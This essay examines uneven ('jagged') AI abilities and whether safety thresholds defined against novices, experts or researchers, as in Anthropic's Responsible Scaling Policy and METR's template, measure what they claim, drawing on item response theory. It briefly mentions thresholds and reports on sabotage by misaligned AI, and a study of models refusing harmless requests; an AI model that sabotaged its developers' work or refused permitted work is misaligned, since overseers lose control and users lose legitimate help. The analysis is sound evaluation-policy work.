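# Uneven AI Abilities and the Validity of Human-Expert Baselines in Safety Thresholds

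## Uneven abilities and the ways safety thresholds refer to people

A safety threshold for an AI system is a level of ability at which a developer has promised, or a regulator requires, a response such as new safeguards or a delayed release. Many thresholds are defined by comparison with people. A model might reach one by outperforming experts, by helping a beginner do what previously took an expert, or by becoming able to take over a researcher's job. These definitions are easy to follow because most readers have a fair idea of what an expert can do. That idea may not carry over to AI systems, because their strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from a person's.

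GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is a recent example. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran it and five rival systems on 55 benchmarks of visual tasks. On questions about medical images Astra scored 86.0%, against 45.5% for people. On visual recognition it scored 77.0%, against 98.9% for people. (OpenAI has since released a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).)

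Rasheed and colleagues took the human figures from the benchmarks, and their table does not identify the people tested, so the medical result alone does not show that Astra outperforms specialist doctors. They also preferred benchmarks on which current systems still had room to improve, which probably makes the recognition gap look wider than it would be on everyday pictures. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does specify the class of experts, reporting that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

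In this field, a capability is something a system can do when people make a serious attempt to get it to. The same model may do far better with a good prompt, more computing time or a set of tools, and researchers call the search for such conditions elicitation. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To compare that score with human performance, researchers need a human baseline, which they get by giving the same problems to a defined group of people and recording how they do. A threshold sets a level of capability and attaches a commitment to it. It is human-indexed if its wording refers to what some class of people can do, alone or with AI help.

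A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the pattern in people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to draw one. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the standard deviation σ of the human scores:

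z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores +1.99 on a mathematics competition (13.20 points, against a human mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5) and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles (41%, against a mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points). Morris and colleagues also combine such values into a single jaggedness index. They offer the numbers only as an illustration. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom they treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from people who were not selected in this way. Because the two scores use different comparison groups, the gap between them has no simple interpretation.

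### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers noticed that AI abilities were uneven before there was a term for it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that a computer could more easily match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that perception and movement are products of a very long history of natural selection, so people do them without noticeable effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

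Moravec's paradox predicts that reasoning will be easy for machines and physical tasks will be difficult, and some current evidence still fits. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) tested how well Astra could control robots after studying demonstrations, with up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra came close to the maximum score on several simulated benchmarks. On real robots, it was good at picking things up from a table but still had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long sequences of actions. Extra attempts were also less practical than in simulation, because real robots have mechanical limits and safety constraints.

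The old rule sorts vision tasks badly. Astra matches people at reading text in images (98.1 against 98.0 in the table by Rasheed and colleagues) and at spatial reasoning in two dimensions (96.0 against 95.8), but trails them by eleven points at counting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) found a much larger gap on tasks that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% on the exam's 85 items. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which then led most reasoning and coding leaderboards, scored 3.5%. Coding agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, so a good part of the weakness depended on the tools the systems had. The study did not test Astra.

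The current vocabulary dates from 2023. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick recalls that he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" to describe how AI did some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people would expect the work to be. Their experiment with consultants made the phrase popular. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) cites Joshua Gans, who attributes the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* was also using the word "jagged", and in it Bengio and colleagues give counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long workflows as examples of what AI does badly.

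Calling a model "jagged" means only that its strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Unlike Moravec's paradox, the term doesn't predict which tasks will be hard. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric", and by their definition a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

Human abilities are uneven too. Almost anyone can recognise a friend's face at once, but almost nobody can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, which a basic pocket calculator can do. This pattern doesn't seem jagged to us because we use it as the baseline. Individuals also differ from one another, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. If a model translates better than the average adult but worse than a professional translator, translation counts as a strength in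 the first comparison and a weakness in the second.

### Four ways a threshold can refer to people

Human-indexed thresholds refer to people in four ways, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A harmless example makes them easier to distinguish. Suppose an authority is worried about AI systems that can repair antique clocks.

An authority might compare a model with experts and decide to act once the model diagnoses faulty clocks more accurately than professional clockmakers do. To test this, the authority needs a set of clocks with known faults, a group of clockmakers chosen by a stated criterion, and the same information and working conditions for both sides. Equal conditions are hard to arrange. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 737 of 800 simulated robot tasks that require memory, or 92.1%, compared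 with 90.5% for people in an earlier study. But the people had used a different interface, and the simulator paused while Astra computed its next move. The human figure is also within the margin of error around Astra's, so these results don't show that the model is better than people at the tasks.

The authority may care more about what customers can do with the model than about the model itself. Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what the same kind of person achieves without it. An uplift threshold for clocks might apply once beginners who have never opened a clock get one running much more often with AI help. The natural test is a randomised trial in which half the beginners receive the model, the other half receive only books and a search engine, and the researchers compare how many clocks each group gets running. If the threshold refers to raising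 a beginner to a clockmaker's level, the trial also needs a group of clockmakers, since beginners may improve a lot and still fall well short of expert work.

An exam score for the model cannot replace such a trial. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a person and the model performed together. For example, a model might answer exam questions about escapements correctly and still fail to detect, from a blurred photograph, that the beginner has put a clock wheel in backwards.

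Under a substitution threshold, the authority would act once a model could do the whole job of a museum's clock conservator, including ordering parts, keeping records, and telling a curator that a clock is best left alone. A test would give the model the job for long enough that rare problems arise, and would record how much work people still had to do. The model's performance on its weakest necessary task matters more than its average performance. Mollick describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work the researchers estimated at about twelve person-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused under 1% of the errors, but Mollick thinks they were still enough to keep a human expert in the process.

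However, an email account is not a deep cognitive ability, and a developer could supply one in an afternoon. Mollick himself expects AI to advance in sudden jumps, as laboratories find and fix whichever weakness is holding a system back. A failed substitution test may therefore go out of date very quickly.

The remaining way is to grade tasks by how hard people find them and then see which ones the model can do. A task's human-normed difficulty is measured by people's success rate on it or by the time they need. The authority might act once a model can complete, in half its attempts, repair plans that take a skilled clockmaker eight hours. Eight hours would then be the model's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that it completes at a stated success rate. Testing this requires timing clockmakers on many plans, running the model repeatedly on the same plans, and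 checking that it succeeds less often as the human time increases. If it does not, the authority can learn very little about the model from the eight-hour figure.

How hard people find a task can help predict how well a model will do on it, but still be a poor guide to the model's limits. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting solved 95.3% of the items on which all three human judgments were correct, and 72.5% of the 43 items on which none were.

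### From one ability to another

People who write thresholds usually care about more than the test itself. A clock diagnosis exam matters to the authority because a high mark suggests that the candidate can mend clocks, and for human candidates it is good evidence of that. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Training strengthens the connection, because someone who can diagnose a clock at a professional level has normally spent years at a bench. That person can also handle small screws, knows that a wound mainspring can injure, and notices when a repair has gone wrong. An examiner can test a small part of this knowledge and skill and reasonably infer the rest.

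The question for human-indexed thresholds is whether "expert at X" supports the same conclusions about Y in a model as it does in a person. The argument from training does not apply to a model, because a model has not learned through years of laboratory work. The argument from correlation might apply, but abilities may rise together from one model to another without being related to each other as they are in people. The results of Rasheed and colleagues show both patterns. Astra had the best score of the six systems on 32 of the 34 capabilities they measured, which looks like general ability. Yet it scored 86.0 on medical images, where humans scored 45.5, and only 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, where humans scored 82.0. The systems often found the cell nuclei on a slide but misidentified their type.

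Evaluators also cannot assume that one model's strengths and weaknesses will hold for the next. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six.

Judging a model's other abilities from one result, as one would with a person, can lead an authority to overestimate or underestimate the model. If the model earns expert marks on the clock exam, the authority may assume that it also has practical repair skills it lacks, and impose restrictions too early. But an authority that sees the same model miscount the teeth on a gear may conclude that the model can't help anyone repair a clock, and act too late.

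## Policy documents: thresholds written in terms of novices, experts and researchers

AI developers usually publish their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a document that pairs levels of capability with promised safeguards. Anthropic released the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's promises as if-then commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI) reports that 11 companies have followed Anthropic and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

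Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and its change log gives reasons for many of the revisions. This history shows how a threshold that compares AI with people can change once a company has to apply it to real models.

### Novices, specialists and the year 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, so the "novice" of this threshold has more technical training than a typical member of the public.

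An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explained "help" as a comparison between what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic fixed the year so that it could see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. If it compared each new model with today's internet, which already includes other capable models, every release might look like a small addition to the last. The fixed year makes the test awkward to run, however, because an experimenter can forbid volunteers to use AI but cannot easily give them the web as it stood in 2023. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make. The July 2026 wording of this threshold gives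 no comparison year.

The upper threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the human expertise whose scarcity is now a barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic takes this to mean that a well-resourced team could use the model to complete the whole project, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic specifies that the number of specialists is in the hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

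Under this definition, the model both substitutes for a specialist and raises the abilities of the team it works with. A model with uneven abilities might therefore reach the threshold with one team but not another, depending on whether the team's scientists can do the parts that the model does badly.

Anthropic has rewritten the upper threshold repeatedly. In May 2025 it meant raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) referred to significant help for threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The wording about substituting for a world-leading specialist was added in May 2026. The only reason given in the change log is that it better tracks the threat model of concern, meaning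 the account of who might cause harm and by what route. The damage required is now smaller, but replacing a world-leading specialist is probably harder than giving significant help. The text alone does not show whether the revision brought a given model closer to the threshold.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing, but the February 2026 rewrite removed that listing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that Anthropic may consider a catastrophic cyberattack unlikely.

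Other organisations have written cyber thresholds both with and without a comparison to people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a model policy for developers some way behind the leaders. It suggests testing whether a model can find or exploit software flaws, on tasks up to the complexity that leading experts or cyber-capable organisations can handle. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm (reproduced in Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). This is an outcome threshold, defined by what the system causes rather than by a class of people. An evaluator who uses it needs no human hackers for comparison, but still has to judge from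 simulated attacks how much harm a real one would cause.

A regulator can also set a threshold that refers to neither people nor outcomes. As Schuett and colleagues note, the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. That figure is easy to check, but it does not measure what a model can do.

The table sorts the main wordings by their reference to people.

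| Threshold or test | Source | Kind of reference | Class of people | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic, July 2026 | Uplift | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated; in 2025, the online resources of 2023 |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic, July 2026 | Substitution, within a team that receives uplift | One of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
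| AI research: staff | Anthropic, July 2026 | Substitution | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Cost within a factor of five |
| AI research: pace | Anthropic, July 2026 | Outcome | None | Twice the rate of progress without significant AI contributions |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Anthropic, July 2026 | Outcome | None | None stated |
| AI research: junior post | Anthropic, May 2025 | Substitution | An entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None stated |
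| Autonomy checkpoint | Anthropic, May 2025 | Human-normed difficulty | An expert in the field | Tasks that take the expert 2–8 hours |
| Early warning for biology | METR | Comparison with experts | Human experts on two benchmarks | A score well below theirs |
| Cyberattack tests | METR | Comparison with experts | Leading experts or cyber-capable organisations | Tasks as complex as they can complete |
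| Cyberattack red line | Scientists' statement in Schuett and colleagues | Outcome | None | Serious financial loss or equivalent harm |

### From an entry-level researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed more than any of the others. The company added it in October 2024 because a model that speeds up AI development could bring new dangers faster than anyone can evaluate them. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate what Anthropic called effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

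Anthropic put a number on the higher level. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training were worth a factor of 3. Multiplied together these give the yearly growth:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. An observed or projected thousandfold increase within one year would count as dramatic acceleration.

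In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single one, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that this was already the working definition of AI R&D-5, so Anthropic had kept the higher level and dropped the one about the junior researcher.

At the old, lower threshold, Anthropic had committed to writing an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 drops that commitment and only recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" at the new, higher threshold. Williams and Freund expect that Anthropic's regular risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

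Anthropic has published only general reasons for the change. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said that preset capability levels in general were far more ambiguous than expected. It did not discuss the junior-researcher wording separately, so ambiguity is only the likely reason for dropping it. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

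Under the new wording, readers could take a doubled rate of progress to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. That is a much weaker condition, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, clarified that the rate referred to progress in AI's overall capabilities. If those had been growing by a factor of 9 a year, a doubled rate would mean growth by a factor of 81 a year.

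The April version also reintroduced a comparison with human staff. A model can now reach the threshold in a second way, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Just over a year earlier, the policy had compared models with a single junior colleague.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude another case, one that would have met the April test of speed. Suppose that progress never exceeded a factor of 9 a year before AI tools made a difference, and that it would now have slowed to a factor of 3 without them but stays at 9 with them. Because 3² is 9, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best earlier rate, which here means a factor of 81 (9²). Anthropic reasons that when the factor only stays at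 9, the earlier trend might just be continuing, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A measure of pace has a clear advantage for systems with uneven abilities, because their strengths and weaknesses all affect the rate of progress. Nobody has to decide whether a model that designs good experiments but loses track of its files has automated a junior researcher's job. However, Anthropic has replaced that judgement with another hard one, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. The policy also requires a judgement about whether automation, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly explains any increase in pace.

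Anthropic's new threshold also gives a later warning than the old one. A model that could do a junior researcher's work would reach the old threshold even if the overall pace of progress had not yet changed. Under the new one, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in that pace, or be able to do without its researchers. The company suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. This matters because Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a significant lead applies only to models that reach the new threshold.

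### Ruling a threshold out

Until February 2026, Anthropic treated a model as having passed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule is important for human-indexed thresholds because a company can apply it without establishing that a novice with the model performs like an expert.

Anthropic did this for biology in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include automatic filters against dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the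 time it ended. An ASL-3 designation is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help to novices, but much weaker evidence that the model had made novices dangerous.

Doubt had a different result in AI research, where Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but admitted that this judgement was getting harder to make. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, to avoid relying on subjective assessments alone. The two official outcomes do not show that the model was further from the research threshold than from the biology one.

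In 2025 Anthropic also had a shortcut for ruling out both research thresholds, which was to show that a model could not yet perform, on its own, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That inference is very reliable for a person, since someone who cannot finish a day's programming will not replace a research engineer, but for a model it depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model.

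METR uses expert scores for the same purpose. Under its template, a developer may treat a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk, without expensive testing, if three conditions hold. The model's general abilities must be behind those of the leading models of early 2024, its scores on cheap tests of dangerous capabilities must be substantially below those of human experts and the leading models, and its developer must not have specifically trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the developer must begin more thorough evaluations.

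The template gives human scores for biology only. Experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, compared with 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory procedures, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. For cyberattacks and AI research, METR lists only the scores of other models. METR leaves every cut-off blank for the developer to fill in and advises setting it significantly below the reference scores.

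METR's use of experts is more cautious than a threshold that applies when a model overtakes them, because a model can be dangerous before it matches an expert on an exam, and a wide margin allows for that. The margin protects less well against a model with a narrow strength that the exam does not test. A system trained on biological sequences, for example, could do very badly on multiple-choice questions and still be useful to an attacker, which is presumably why METR includes the condition about training data. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. The method also stops working as models improve. The o1-preview score was already within six points of the experts, and Anthropic's models have since passed most of the quick tests.

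Once cheap tests no longer suffice, METR's template suggests an uplift experiment in which "technical non-experts" carry out harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. In the template's list of hazards, however, the person to worry about is "a nontechnical expert". A developer who copied both phrases would be testing a different group from the one in its threshold.

Anthropic's policy leaves similar room for judgment. In 2024 the company stopped naming its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict and that the best tests change often. The 2026 policy repeats that Anthropic cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. These reasons are sound, but without named tests, outsiders cannot use the published wording and a model's scores to work out what Anthropic should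 have decided.

### Reasons for naming people

Despite these difficulties, one good reason for developers to refer to people in their thresholds is that naming a class of people identifies a threat. Anthropic justified its lower weapons threshold by citing the number of additional people who could cause such damage and the lack of any clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. Many people hold science degrees, but only a few hundred are world-leading specialists in the relevant field, so help at these two levels creates very different dangers.

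The class of people named in a threshold also guides the choice of safeguards. For the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individual users, relatively small teams and opportunistic theft of the model. For the upper one, it recommends defences that hold against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require security that can stop the standard operations of leading hacking organisations. A developer could not tell from a score of 80% on a biology exam which of these defences it needed.

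This kind of wording also makes sense to people outside the field. A legislator who has never heard of ProtocolQA can understand that a chatbot might help a science graduate do what once took a specialist, and can ask the company why it believes otherwise. But two people who both understand "significantly help" can disagree about whether a particular model does it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a list of particular capabilities that would prompt stronger protections. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list would also help attackers, but it means that the public wording is not the full standard the company applied.

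Specialists seem to favour threat models over human uplift studies as a basis for capability thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take part in a survey, which the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in August 2025. They received answers from 166, though not all of them answered every question. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 1.05 for basing thresholds on threat models and 0.61 for basing them on human uplift studies. Respondents agreed more strongly, at 1.21, that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. Private-sector respondents agreed with this less than the rest did, with a mean of 0.67 against 1.46.

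The survey is indirect evidence on whether thresholds should mention novices or experts, because none of its statements addressed that question. The experts also replied two years ago, in September and October 2024, before Anthropic had activated ASL-3 or tried to decide whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Schuett and colleagues add that by asking so much about thresholds, they may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

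Of the 98 statements, the one with the most agreement (1.56) was that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds. The statement that AI companies alone should set them had the least (−1.43). Anthropic's old research threshold would have been hard to reconcile with either result, because it referred to a junior post at Anthropic, and only Anthropic knows exactly what that job involves.

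## Measurement theory: when a test made for people measures the same thing in a model

Under METR's template, a developer compares its model's score on the biology exam ProtocolQA with the score of human experts. The comparison is informative about danger only if the exam measures the same ability in the model as in the experts. Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, because a test written for one group of people can work differently in another. Some of their methods for detecting this also work on AI systems.

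### What a score measures

Psychologists call an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge of laboratory work, a "construct". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its makers claim it measures. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict version of this idea, which requires that the ability or trait exist and that differences in it cause differences in the test result. If half the candidates for a clockmaking exam have bought the answers, the exam fails the second requirement because the scores now depend on who bought the answers.

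Showing that a test is valid mostly means ruling out other explanations for its scores. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) gives the example of a test on which one person appears less scientifically literate than another. The test's makers have to show that the gap does not come from mathematical ability, general intelligence, chance or demographic differences. Validity evidence also supports only a particular claim for a particular use, so a questionnaire that is good enough for research may be unfit for a clinic. By the same reasoning, decades of evidence that an exam identifies good clockmakers would not justify using it to decide when to restrict an AI model.

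Federiakin thinks that benchmark developers, by contrast, usually treat a benchmark implicitly as a sample of all the tasks that a skill covers, and make the sample very large because models don't get tired. But a skill such as mathematical reasoning applies in endlessly many situations, so thousands of questions may still leave out an important part of it. This matters less when testing people, because those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

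### Fitting one number to an uneven profile

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and questions on a single scale. Exam boards use it to compare candidates, and AI researchers use it to build general capability indices. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question, or item. The two share a scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Test makers estimate a and b from many people's answers, and commonly set the scale so that the average person has an ability of 0.

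Suppose a clockmaking exam has an easy item at b = −2 and a hard one at b = +2, both with a = 1. The average person gets the easy item right 88% of the time and the hard one 12% of the time. An evaluator then runs a model on each item repeatedly, and it gets the hard one right in 88% of its attempts. A success rate of 88% means that ability is two units above difficulty, so θ = 4. That is six units above the easy item, for which the formula predicts:

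1 / (1 + exp(−6)) ≈ 99.8%

If the model gets the easy item right only half the time, that result implies an ability of θ = −2, and no single value of θ describes the model.

Changing the discrimination values doesn't help. A 50% score on the easy item implies θ = −2 whatever the value of a, and at that ability any positive a predicts less than 50% on the hard item. Allowing for lucky guesses doesn't help either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also uses a version of the formula with a minimum chance of success, c, for test-takers who know almost nothing. With c at 25%, as on a four-option question, the two estimates of the model's ability become 3.7 and −2.7, slightly further apart than before.

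An evaluator who looked only at the model's average score of 69% would greatly overestimate its reliability on easy work and underestimate its ability on hard work. With a = 1, that average corresponds to an ability of about 1.6, which predicts 97% on the easy item and 41% on the hard one. The prediction for the hard item is less than half the model's actual success rate.

### When equal ability gives unequal chances

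Comparing the scores of two groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of answers to the test, ξ (xi) is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once we know a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. If a clockmaking exam is invariant between people and models, a clockmaker and a model of equal ability have the same chance of getting each item right.

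Differential item functioning is the failure of this condition on a particular item, so that test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a uniform kind, in which the item's difficulty shifts by a constant amount across the range of ability. If we trusted the hard item in the example and took the model's ability to be 4, its 50% score on the "easy" item would mean that this item has a difficulty of +4 for the model, six units above its difficulty for people. An evaluator would need a group of models to show that the item works differently for models in general.

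Dhar and colleagues ran such an analysis on about 100 language models, comparing languages rather than people and machines. They gave the models translated versions of the same benchmarks and tested whether individual questions became easier or harder than the English originals, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. On average, difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3% of the questions tested on a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Among the shifted questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the leading systems may be more consistent across languages.

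This kind of analysis has to match the groups on ability, which it estimates from the same test. If every item were two units easier for models because they had seen similar questions in training, the results would look exactly as if the models had two more units of ability, because the formula depends only on θ − b. No individual item would look unusual. Researchers address this problem by choosing anchor items that they believe work the same way in both groups. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. It is much less clear which questions could serve as anchors between people and models.

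A test question that works differently in two groups may still be a good question. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the wording of 42,180 school test questions. Many of the words that predicted DIF belonged to small topics that the tests were meant to cover. Likewise, if a question about counting gear teeth is much harder for models than for equally able people, its wording may confuse the models, or the models may be bad at counting. Deleting the question would make the formula fit better, but if the models are bad at counting, it would also hide that weakness.

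### How far the evidence from personality tests goes

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for it. They compare current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. Any number it displayed would not measure a pulse, because the robot has none. Test makers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular human population, so the calibration may not hold for a model. The trait may not carry over either. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and a model may not vary in the same ways.

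In their worked example, they gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 100 times and examined an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In people, this item measures open-mindedness. Its factor loading, which shows how strongly answers move with the trait, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, so open-mindedness explained about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%. They also had to drop 18 items from the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

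This is thin evidence for a broad conclusion, because it concerns one item and one old model, and the variation came from running that model repeatedly. Giving one person a questionnaire a hundred times would be a poor way to find out whether it distinguishes between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they argue that the questionnaire is unusable for GPT-4 whichever explanation is right. They also rightly point out that a "human-like" average score proves very little. Human averages on a five-point scale tend to lie near the middle, and because some questions are reverse-scored, a system that always picks the same option can also average near the middle.

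A test can be reliable without being valid, even if its author designed it for AI. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, instead of using vocabulary meant for people. The answers from 25 models formed five scales with excellent reliability, meaning that the questions within each scale agreed closely with one another. But when 151 people rated the models' responses to ordinary prompts, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the questionnaire. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, whereas the human raters found it slightly more guarded.

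Contreras attributes the gap to self-report, and if he is right, the result is only weak evidence about tests of ability. A model can describe itself as inventive without inventing anything, but when it solves a new mathematics problem, it has done what the test is meant to measure. The low loading in Sühr and colleagues' example therefore can't be used to estimate how badly a mathematics or biology exam would fail, though it does show why someone has to check whether such exams measure the same thing in models.

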